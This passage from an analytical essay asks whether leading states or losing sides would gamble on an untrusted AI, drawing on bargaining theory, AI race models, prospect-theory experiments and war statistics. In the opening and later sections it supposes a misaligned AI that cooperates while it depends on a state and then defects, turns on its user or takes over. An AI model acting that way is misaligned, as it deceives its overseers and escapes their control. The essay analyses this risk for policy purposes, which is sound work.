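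The AI could also be an untrustworthy partner. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to conflicts between humans and AI systems that have human-level abilities and conflicting goals. It argues that the two sides would struggle to make lasting bargains because the AI's power would keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps. The same problem could arise when a state enlists an AI. A misaligned AI might cooperate while it depended on the state for computers and protection, but it could not commit to cooperating once it no longer needed them. The state would then have, inside its own government or armed forces, an AI it could trust no more than its rival.

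Fearon also argues that if a declining state could commit itself to fight later rather than give in, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have no need to fight now. A machine that would retaliate automatically might provide that commitment, and the lack of human control would then be part of its value. But this works only if the rival expects the machine to do what its owner threatens, so a simple automatic system suits the purpose better than an AI whose goals are in doubt.

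### Retrenchment, allies and deals

A declining state has other options, and any of them could make an untrusted AI less attractive. It can retrench, which means giving up some foreign commitments so that the rest match its resources. Levy notes that Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century. Parent and MacDonald conclude that aggressive responses to decline are the exception (reviewed in Defense One, 2018).

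A declining state can also find allies or rebuild its economy. In his 1987 article, Levy doubts that great powers like to rely on allies for their long-term security, because alliances change with domestic politics and leave the source of the threat in place. Economic renewal addresses the cause but takes a long time. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive AI system within two years may find both too slow. It could still spend those two years making its own AI safer, or use a less capable system that it trusts.

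A deal with the rising state is harder but still possible. Fearon points out that the rising state may have reason to limit its own growth or transfer some of its power, since this could prevent a preventive attack. European states once did this through "compensation," in which a state that gained territory was expected to allow the others comparable gains. An AI equivalent might be sharing access to a powerful system or limiting its capabilities.

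Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could reassure its rivals without giving up its lead. Its promises may mean little after a large shift in power, because it could gain more by breaking them than it would lose in reputation. A government's intentions may also change as domination becomes possible. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample its rivals even if it later wanted to.

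They are more hopeful when the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible or thinks that it would eventually catch up, because modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. Either belief should also make the rival less willing to gamble on an untrusted AI, since it would have more to gain from waiting. But waiting has its own dangers. Levy reports that Britain appeased Germany in the mid-1930s mainly because it expected Germany's advantage to be temporary.

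## Models of races to build a risky technology

Waiting is also dangerous if a rival is about to build a technology that would settle the contest. Game theorists have modelled such races, in which a competitor can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Knowingly deploying an AI that might cause a disaster means relying on an untrusted system, so these models are relevant to whether leaders or laggards are more likely to do so.

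### Wide and narrow leads

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

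Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is

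lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1, where the lead is the gap in capability between the top two teams. The table gives two cases with an enmity of 0.8.

| | Wide lead | Narrow lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in capability | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Leader's safety | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Safety below which the second team would win | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Second team's payoff if the leader wins | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Chance of disaster | 25% | 90% |

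With the wide lead, the second team gains nothing by overtaking. It could win only by cutting its safety below 0.15, which would leave it less than a 15% chance of success. Letting the leader win gives it a 75% chance of an outcome worth 0.2 to it, or 0.15 on average. The leader has reason not to raise its safety to 0.9, because the second team could then win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which would be worth more to it than letting the leader win (0.18).

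All the danger in this version comes from the leader, because the second team never builds its AI. But the leader cuts safety only because a close rival would otherwise overtake it. The result supports the claim about strong states, though a frontrunner far enough ahead is perfectly safe. The leader reacts to where its rival is now, so the model does not describe a frontrunner that is comfortably ahead today and fears being overtaken in five years.

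### What competitors know about each other

The answer changes if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risk, because they suspect they are behind. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 plus its enmity. At an enmity of 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a team with a capability of 0.18 chooses 0.1. A weak team's recklessness causes a disaster only if the team wins, which can happen only when its rivals are even weaker.

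Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't even know their own capability, perhaps because nobody knows how hard the technology is to build. The capability range is the largest possible difference in capability between teams. The wider the range, the more skill matters relative to cutting safety. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Capability range | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
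|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. More enmity and more teams make the race more dangerous in this model. However, extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team is then unlikely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

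*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. The state with the higher score usually wins, and how often it does depends on the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 in the score gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 62% at 5 and more than 99% at 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

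When capabilities are public knowledge in the model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the second effect is stronger only when decisiveness is above about 6. Otherwise secrecy is more dangerous, because states that believe they are weak take risks they would avoid if they knew how far behind they were.

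A state can misjudge its position in a race, so one that is ahead may act as if it were behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the race to build intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, Argentina and Brazil had the technical means to build nuclear weapons but knew they were far behind the nuclear powers, and they stayed out of the race. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and the missile race is better evidence of haste than of neglected safety.

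Two extensions of the model make weaker competitors more important. If the eventual loser also runs risky tests, its carelessness can cause a disaster. States then have less reason to be careful, because each controls less of the total danger. When enmity is below its maximum and each state knows only its own capability, the greatest risk comes from moderately strong states rather than the weakest. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a democracy takes more risks against an autocracy that cuts safety than against another democracy.

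### Laggards that deploy early

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets the laggard act before the leader has finished. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they either wait or deploy a version of it. A more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster for both. States have a reason to wait because one that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

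A simplified version of the laggard's choice resembles the losing leader's decision to enlist an AI. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. Deploying now gives it a chance p of winning and a chance q of causing a disaster. Using their payoffs, it deploys when

p × enmity > q × (1 − enmity)

As before, the left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss.

| Laggard (all numbers invented) | p | q | Enmity | Expected gain | Expected loss | Choice |
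|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, bitter rivalry | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.04 | Deploys |
| Capable, mild rivalry | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | Waits |
| Weak, bitter rivalry | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Waits |

In the full model the laggard might catch up, which makes waiting more attractive, but the pattern is otherwise the same. A laggard gambles if it hates losing and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working. If it catches up, it often becomes more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a capable laggard that hates losing. This is the opposite of the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model when all positions are known.

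The two models disagree because they give the laggard different options. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes one decision, and a laggard with a lower score never builds anything. In the later model, a laggard can deploy an inferior system while the leader is still waiting. The later model seems closer to the case of a state that puts an imperfect AI in charge of its armed forces, while the earlier one fits a contest in which only the most advanced system matters.

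The laggard's gamble can also make the leader less careful. Stafford and colleagues find that the leader may deploy a riskier version to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. An analyst who looked only at the leader's decision would miss that the laggard's gamble provoked it.

They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they can throughout the race if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back until it catches up, and above 20% the leader can hold back as well. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make both states more reckless. This implies that an untrusted AI safe enough to tempt people may do more harm than one that everybody fears.

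### Races between equals

Several recent models show when a powerful state might race despite knowing the danger. Because these models assume the competitors are equal, they cannot show whether a leader or a laggard is more reckless.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give two countries a choice between careful and accelerated development. Let A be the value of developing artificial general intelligence first, B the value of coming second, and x the chance that a careful country beats one that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

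(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 24. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If c is 40, the reason to race is fear of the rival rather than greed for the prize. Neither country wants to accelerate if it expects the other to be careful, but each will if it expects the other to accelerate, because it then loses 40 either way.

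Abraham and colleagues extend the model to repeated decisions. Cooperation becomes easier if the technology is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It also depends on each country being able to check what the other is doing.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models competition between the United States and China as a game. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium of the basic game is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes the accumulated risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Sabotage matters here because a state that can slow its rival has less need to rush its own AI.

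### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes the strongest claim about rational recklessness. It uses real-options theory, in which uncertainty normally gives investors a reason to delay irreversible decisions. In Tan's model, fear of a rival can remove that reason.

Let V be the value of winning, s the chance that the AI is safe, L the loss from a catastrophe and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the two players get

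first to deploy: sV − (1 − s)L − I

the other player: −(1 − s)L

Both players expect the same loss from a catastrophe, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying with letting its rival deploy. The player deploys whenever sV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which a player deploys even though its expected payoff is negative. A larger L makes this region bigger.

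In the table, V is 100, s is 0.6 and I is 6. The last two columns are an addition to the model. They show how likely a player must think its rival is to deploy before the player should deploy too, assuming both get 0 if neither deploys.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Neither deploys | Deploy if the rival's chance of deploying is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | −20 | 0 | Any level |
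| 200 | −26 | −80 | 0 | About 33% |
| 2,000 | −746 | −800 | 0 | About 93% |

Tan finds that deploying first is always better than letting the rival do it, assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will not hold back. But a player who only suspects that the rival will deploy should be much more cautious when the possible catastrophe is larger. Leaders who are sure the rival will deploy may be impossible to deter, but a small doubt about the rival's intentions can be enough to stop them.

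*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and reaches a less bleak conclusion. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is past a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. When the risk is moderate, both racing and holding back can be equilibria, and a higher risk favours holding back. But a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development.

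Tan also considers players who distrust their own AI but distrust their rival's more. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 200, and a player thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Its advantage from deploying first rises from 54 to 74. Tan calls the extra 20 the "saviour premium". With these numbers, a player that expects its rival to deploy would deploy first even if the prize were worthless, because it thinks this would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 50% to 40%. If each side thinks this about the other, both have a moral reason to rush. This motive fits a leader or close second far better than a losing side, which would have to believe that its makeshift system was safer than the frontrunner's.

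### Assumptions that decide the answer

The models predict the worst outcomes when the winner takes everything. In the narrow-lead example, reducing enmity from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.4. In Tan's example with a loss of 200, the suicide region disappears only if the loser gets about 48% of the prize. High stakes make both leaders and laggards more reckless, so assuming that the winner takes everything doesn't favour either claim.

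A more important difference between Tan's argument and that of Stafford and colleagues is that Tan's depends on the disaster being shared. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the danger falls only on the player who ignores safety. A player can then protect itself by being careful, so Tan's cancellation no longer works. Tan draws a similar contrast with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. But Stafford and colleagues find that a desperate laggard may still gamble when the danger is mostly its own. Their argument, unlike Tan's, therefore applies to a state whose AI might destroy its government without threatening the world.

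The models also assume that competitors cannot catch up by spending more instead of taking more risk. Armstrong and colleagues fix each competitor's capability in advance, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues, while Stafford and colleagues let knowledge grow at a fixed average rate. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets greatly. If more spending can speed up development, the models probably overstate how often rich states need to cut safety. A poor or besieged state would have fewer ways to avoid doing so.

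### Leaders, laggards and losing sides

| Model | Who takes the risk | When | Claim it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities public | The leader | A rival is close behind | Strong states |
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities private | Weak teams | They know only their own weakness | Weaker actors, if they can win |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Close rivals, or states that think they are behind | Small advantages are decisive, or capabilities are secret | Mostly strong states |
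| Stafford and colleagues | A capable laggard, and sometimes the leader in response | Enmity is high | Close seconds |
| Abraham and colleagues | Both countries | The prize outweighs the danger, or each expects the other to race | Strong states, but not leaders in particular |
| Root | Both countries | Sabotage or a first strike pays | Strong states, but not leaders in particular |
| Tan | Whoever can deploy first | It expects its rival to deploy | Strong states, but not leaders in particular |

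Most of these models support the claim about strong states partly because they include only players with some chance of winning the race. A government losing a war usually has no such chance, and in Stafford and colleagues' model a laggard that weak gives up. But a losing side doesn't need to build the best AI in the world. It could use an existing system against one enemy, a case these models don't describe.

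The models also leave out the most desperate players. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider an enmity above 1, and Stafford and colleagues keep it below 1, so losing is never worse than a disaster. For a losing leader who expects to be killed, losing may be as bad as a disaster, and any chance of victory would then justify the gamble.

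## Experiments on risk-taking when people face losses

The formal models assume that decision-makers multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose whatever is best on average. In experiments, people break this rule in consistent ways that depend on whether they think they are gaining or losing. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described these patterns in 1979 in prospect theory. If the theory holds for political leaders, a losing side might gamble on an untrusted AI even when the gamble is bad for both its leader and the country.

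### Gains, losses and probabilities

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, the state of affairs they treat as normal. A minister who expected his budget to grow by 10% may feel that he has lost money if it grows by 3%. People also dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size (loss aversion). Each extra unit matters less to them the further they are from the reference point (diminishing sensitivity), so going from a loss of 100 to a loss of 200 feels worse than going from 1,100 to 1,200. Finally, they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones.

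Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on these tendencies:

value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

weight of a probability p = p^k ÷ [p^k + (1 − p)^k]^(1/k)

where k is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The exponent of 0.88 produces the diminishing sensitivity, and the 2.25 means that a loss feels more than twice as large as an equal gain. If a gamble has only one possible loss, its value is the value of that loss times the weight of its probability.

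The estimates are medians for 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and guaranteed sums of money. The table applies these estimates to two choices.

| Option | Average loss | Value in prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 80 | 80 | −106 |
| 85% chance of losing 100 | 85 | −93 |
| Certain loss of 6 | 6 | −11 |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | 5 | −14 |

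In the first choice, the theory predicts that people will gamble, even though the average loss is larger. They treat the 85% chance as if it were about 72%, and losing 100 doesn't feel much worse than losing 80. In the second choice, they treat the 5% chance as if it were about 11%, so they accept the certain loss, as people do when they buy insurance.

The students took the riskier option in 87% of their choices when a loss had a probability of at least 50%, but took the safer option in 80% when the probability was 10% or less. The typical student found a 95% chance of losing $100 no worse than a certain loss of $84, but would pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100.

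A government that faces near-certain defeat has a choice like the first pair of options. A frontrunner that sees a small chance of being overtaken has a choice closer to the second pair, and the theory predicts that it will accept a small certain loss to avoid the risk. If the certain loss equals the gamble's average loss, the 1992 estimates imply that people switch from insuring to gambling when the chance of the loss passes about 25%. The formulas don't include strength, so a frontrunner that thinks it will probably lose its lead should behave like a losing side.

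Loss aversion should also restrain a frontrunner that is content with its position. Tversky and Kahneman found that people would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they stood to win about $202. By the same ratio, such a frontrunner would gamble on an AI that was equally likely to help or harm it only if the possible gain were about twice the possible loss.

### When the AI could be worse than defeat

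The 85% gamble risks a loss only a quarter larger than the certain one, but an AI that turned on its user might do much more damage. Suppose a losing side expects a certain loss of 80, and using an AI will either prevent that loss entirely or leave the side with a larger one. The next table shows how large the larger loss can be before the side should refuse to use the AI.

| Chance that the AI rescues it (all numbers invented) | Largest acceptable loss, judged by averages | Largest acceptable loss in prospect theory |
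|---|---|---|
| 15% | 94 | 117 |
| 50% | 160 | 196 |

Under prospect theory, the limit is about a quarter higher in both rows. The losing side is therefore more reckless, but still not indifferent to what the AI might do. A leader who thinks an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as defeat should still refuse to gamble at these odds.

The same formulas can make the gamble less attractive to a strong state in ordinary decline. In the earlier example, the declining state that expected its rival to take the whole stake after one period would have accepted up to about a 6% chance that the AI turned on it. If that state treats its present share of the stake as the reference point, the limit falls to about 3% under prospect theory, because the state gives too much weight to a small chance of catastrophe.

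So the psychology widens the gap between the two kinds of actor in these examples. It makes a side facing certain ruin more likely to gamble on the AI, and a state facing a modest decline with a lot left to lose less likely to. The second effect depends on the state noticing the small chance, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may ignore very small probabilities completely or greatly overweight them.

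### What a frontrunner would count as insurance

Insurance means accepting a small, certain loss to avoid an uncertain one. A frontrunner could insure itself by spending more on computers or on protecting its systems from theft, which would reduce the chance that a rival catches up. It could also slow down and test its systems for longer, giving up part of its lead to reduce the chance that one of them turns on it.

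Racing with an untrusted AI doesn't fit this definition, because it replaces one uncertain loss with another. Suppose the frontrunner has a 5% chance of losing 100 to a rival if it waits, and a 1% chance of losing 500 to its own AI if it races. The average loss is 5 either way. Prospect theory values waiting at −14 and racing at −21, so a frontrunner that took both dangers seriously would wait.

A frontrunner that ignored the 1% risk from the AI would see racing as the cautious choice, because racing would seem to remove the danger from the rival with no downside. A frontrunner could also make the reverse mistake and see no reason to hurry because it thought nobody could catch it. The theory doesn't predict which small danger leaders will ignore. They seem more likely to ignore the AI, because an AI takeover has never happened, while a rival company or country is familiar and releases products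 that everyone can see.

A frontrunner that fears its rival enough may also gamble instead of insuring itself against loss. If it believes that it will almost certainly be overtaken unless it hands its research to an AI, waiting looks like a certain loss. It then has the same reason to gamble as a losing side, and a far better AI to gamble on. A warning that a rival is about to take the lead could therefore lead a frontrunner to gamble even if the warning were wrong.

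People also care about where a risk comes from. Tversky and Kahneman cite Ellsberg's finding that people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of coloured balls than on one with an unknown mix. Since nobody knows how likely an AI is to turn on its user, this preference should make everyone more reluctant to gamble on one. But Tversky and Kahneman also cite research by Heath and Tversky in which people often preferred a bet with vague odds in their own field to a bet on pure chance with clear odds. AI developers may feel confident about betting on their own systems. A general on the losing side is more likely to feel that way about an offensive, so if he wants a last gamble, he may choose an offensive over an AI.

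### Replication in 19 countries

Kahneman and Tversky put their 1979 questions to small groups of students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues put 17 of the 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums of money to local incomes. Kahneman and Tversky had based their argument on 13 comparisons between pairs of questions. Twelve of these gave the same result when all the countries were combined, although 77% of the effects on individual questions were smaller than in 1979.

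The reflection effect, in which people reverse their attitude to risk when gains become losses, is the most relevant result here but also the weakest. It appeared in 73% of the tests, and that rate varied widely with the choice people were offered. The other effects appeared in all 19 countries.

| Choice between losses | Share of countries where the reversal appeared |
|---|---|
| Certain loss of 3,000, or 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 100% |
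| 25% chance of losing 3,000, or 20% chance of losing 4,000 | 16% |
| Certain loss of 5, or 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | 63% |

In the first row, which resembles a losing side's choice, the reversal between gains and losses appeared everywhere. The evidence is less consistent for the third row, which resembles a frontrunner's decision about insurance. The reversal in that row was not statistically significant among the quarter of participants who joined through a paid survey platform. In the second row, neither option is certain. In 1979, 65% of people chose the 20% chance of 4,000 when it was a gain and 42% when it was a loss. In the replication, 51% chose it in both cases.

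The replication therefore supports the prediction about losing sides better than the one about frontrunners. It also suggests that the temptation to gamble depends on the alternative being a certain loss. Many governments in losing wars still see some chance of a stalemate, a foreign rescue or the enemy's collapse, so they may be much less tempted to gamble than a government that has given up hope of all three.

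Knowing about loss aversion seems to change people's choices little. About a third of the participants said they had heard of it, and this made a small difference in only two of the 13 comparisons. Explaining the bias to a desperate leader probably wouldn't help much.

### Politicians and other experienced decision-makers

Political leaders might behave differently from survey participants, because they have more practice at risky decisions or because politics attracts unusual people. Researchers have tested this by giving serving politicians a well-known problem, in which they choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die. The second has about a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Both programmes average 400 deaths, and describing them in terms of lives saved doesn't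 change their outcomes.

Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* (2014) reported results for 154 members of parliament in three countries. The shares who chose the risky programme were 82%, 68% and 79% when the question mentioned deaths, and 40%, 53% and 34% when it mentioned lives saved. The change in wording alone made a difference of 15 to 45 percentage points. The research team later published its work as Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), *Nonrepresentative Representatives*. The team also found that politicians were more inclined than other people to persist with a policy because they had already spent money on it. That tendency could matter after a government has enlisted an AI and sees signs of trouble.

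Other experiments found politicians somewhat less prone to these patterns. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament standard gambles with real payments, as well as hypothetical political decisions. The politicians departed from choosing the option with the best average outcome in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. In an experiment described in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians also violated the standard theory of rational choice, but when facing losses they were less attracted to risk than students were.

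The evidence on whether experience changes how people take risks is mixed. *In a league of their own*, a chapter by Vis and Stolwijk, cites one study in which more experienced decision-makers came closer to the standard theory and another in which they did not. Tversky and Kahneman mention a study of experienced oil executives who showed the usual pattern with large but hypothetical sums. It seems reasonable to expect the same tendencies in heads of government, perhaps in a weaker form. But none of the participants in these experiments was running a war, and legislators rarely have to make such decisions alone.

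Linde and Vis also found that votes did more than policy to determine the politicians' reference point. This fits the models of gambling for resurrection, in which a leader cares about keeping office. So a politician can be facing a loss even while his country is winning. A president whose country has the world's best AI might be more tempted to take a risk with it if he were about to lose an election.

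### Relative decline as a loss

Scholars of international relations have used prospect theory to explain why strong states take risks. In his 1987 article on declining powers, Levy applied it to preventive war. Leaders who treat their country's present position as normal will see decline as an almost certain loss. They may then choose a risky war to avoid that loss, even if peace would be better on average.

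In later work, Levy pointed out that people get used to gains faster than they get used to losses. If one state takes territory from another, the winner soon regards the territory as its own, while the loser still regards it as stolen. Both then see giving it up as a loss and may take risks to avoid that. Similarly, a country that had just taken the lead in AI might soon see first place as normal, while the country it overtook might still see it as rightfully its own.

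McDermott (1998), in *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, used prospect theory to compare decisions by American presidents. Jimmy Carter approved a dangerous mission to rescue American hostages from Iran in April 1980, when they had been captive for months and he was in political trouble at home. Dwight Eisenhower, who was popular and led a country in a strong position, chose a cautious policy in the Suez crisis of 1956. Carter was leading a superpower, so weakness in the usual sense doesn't explain the difference. The risk he took was also limited, because the mission did not endanger the United States itself.

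In *Balancing Risks*, Taliaferro (2004) asks why great powers intervene in distant regions where they have little at stake, and why they persist when it goes badly. He argues that leaders compare their country's power and prestige with the level they expect it to have, and accept large risks to avoid a loss when they see it falling short. His cases include Germany in the Moroccan crisis of 1905, the United States in Korea and Japan's decision for war in 1941. Analysts have explained Vladimir Putin's decisions on Ukraine in similar terms.

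Taliaferro's work supports, in one respect, the claim that strong states would gamble on an untrusted AI. In the earlier example of a declining state, the gamble became attractive only when decline threatened the state's survival, but the leaders Taliaferro studied also took risks over prestige. If he is right, the world's leading power might enlist an untrusted AI to avoid becoming second, even though it would still be rich and safe.

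But the cases don't establish how common this is, because the authors chose interesting ones. A gradual decline may also never feel like a loss. If a country's position slips by 1% a year, its leaders can get used to each change before the next. A sudden shock, such as a rival's release of a much better system, leaves them no time to adjust. In Fearon's and Powell's models, sudden shifts are also more dangerous than gradual ones, but for a different reason.

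It is also hard to tell from a leader's behaviour whether psychology influenced the decision. A declining state that starts a war may be trying to escape a sure loss, as Levy suggests, or correctly judging that it will do worse by waiting, as in Fearon's model. A losing leader who fights on may be afraid of prison. These explanations usually predict the same decision in historical cases, but experiments can separate them because the researcher controls the odds and the payoffs.

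### Reference points chosen after the fact

Prospect theory can explain almost any decision if the analyst is free to choose the reference point. The leader in the earlier example must choose between a certain loss of 80 and an 85% chance of losing 100. If he compares both options with his position before the war, he gambles. If he has already accepted defeat and measures from there, the same gamble gives him a 15% chance of gaining 80 and an 85% chance of losing another 20. The gamble is then worth about −12 and refusing is worth 0, so he refuses. An analyst who already knew his decision could explain it either way by assuming the reference point that fits.

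Vieider and Vis (2019), in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, criticise political scientists for using parts of the theory selectively and for fitting it to decisions after the fact. The best reply is to identify the reference point from evidence that predates the decision, such as private papers, opinion polls and records of what leaders expected. McDermott tried to assess whether each president saw himself as winning or losing separately from assessing how risky his choice was. This approach makes the argument testable, though leaders may talk about losses to justify a gamble they want for other reasons.

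If a leader refuses to gamble on an untrusted AI once he accepts defeat as normal, other governments could try to help him accept it before anyone offers him one. A settlement he can present as preserving something, such as his capital or his army, might work better than one of equal value that lists what he must give up. Levy's observation that people don't get used to losses easily suggests that this would be slow.

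### Decisions by groups

Most of the experiments studied people who chose alone, while governments and companies usually make important decisions in groups. A group might correct its members' biases or strengthen them, depending on how it decides. Suppose each of five ministers independently has a 70% chance of favouring a gamble on the AI. A majority will favour it about 84% of the time. If any one minister can veto it, the chance that it goes ahead falls to about 17%.

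Real ministers influence each other. If the head of government opens the meeting by describing defeat as certain, all five ministers may adopt the same reference point, and a majority vote then provides little protection.

Losing governments are probably more dangerous than the experiments on individuals suggest, because their rulers tend to dismiss sceptics and make decisions with a smaller group of people who share their fate. A frontrunner in a rich democracy has more officials, courts and legislators who could object. But a company's leaders can also be a small group, and they may all have the same reasons to fear falling behind.

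### Stakes beyond the laboratory

The students in the 1992 experiment considered gambles of up to $400, and their payment didn't depend on their choices. Ruggeri and colleagues also used imaginary money. Tversky and Kahneman say that researchers have found little difference between real and imaginary payments. They cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata at Beijing University, where the highest-paid students earned about three times their normal monthly income. Even at those stakes, the students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value.

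The experiment with students in Beijing shows that people still overweight small probabilities when the money matters to them. It doesn't show that people gamble to avoid large losses, because the students could win money but not lose any. The students also showed little of the usual caution about likely gains. Researchers cannot ethically ruin people in an experiment, so the evidence on losses comes from small sums and imaginary cases.

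The formula is doubtful when the loss is a country or a life. An exponent of 0.88 implies that a loss ten times as large feels about 7.6 times as bad, but the experiments don't show that this holds for losses as large as the destruction of a state. Some leaders may treat an AI takeover as just a larger defeat, which would make the gamble easier to accept. Others may see it as a different kind of loss and refuse the gamble at any odds.

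## Statistical studies of declining states and losing leaders

Real wars put whole countries at stake, which experiments can't do. Researchers have counted how often declining states went to war and studied how leaders behaved when a war was going badly. None of these studies involved AI, but they show how often governments in each position took a grave risk. That is the closest available evidence of how often such governments might enlist an AI they distrust.

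### When one great power overtakes another

Organski and Kugler tested power transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using total economic output to compare the strongest powers from 1860 onwards. War broke out between these powers only in periods when one overtook another. About half of the overtakings led to war, though there were only about ten.

In *Escalation to world war*, Houweling and Siccama (1992) ran a similar test on a larger set of 119 pairs of great powers between 1816 and 1975. They divided these years into eight periods, mostly of about 20 years, and used an index of relative power to see whether one member of each pair overtook the other.

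| Pairs of great powers | Fought, with an overtaking | Fought, without one |
|---|---|---|
| All great powers | 12 of 26 (46%) | 21 of 93 (23%) |
| Three or four strongest only | 8 of 17 (47%) | 3 of 19 (16%) |

Pairs in which one state overtook the other were two to three times as likely to fight as other pairs, although more than half of them stayed at peace. The evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because each world war accounts for several of the pairs that fought. For example, the United States counts as an overtaking state at war in the period 1896–1914, although it joined the First World War only in 1917, after Germany's submarine campaign. A 20-year period can also include a war that began before the overtaking.

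These figures do not show who attacked or why. Houweling and Siccama say they know of no study of how leaders in such periods described their own changing position.

Charles Doran tested whether war was associated with turning points in a state's relative power, such as a peak or a change in its rate of growth. Among the strongest powers, there was war in 11 of the 20 cases with a turning point and in none of the 16 without one. This fits Beckley's argument about powers past their peak, but some turning points mark a recovery, and leaders may not recognise a turning point until years later.

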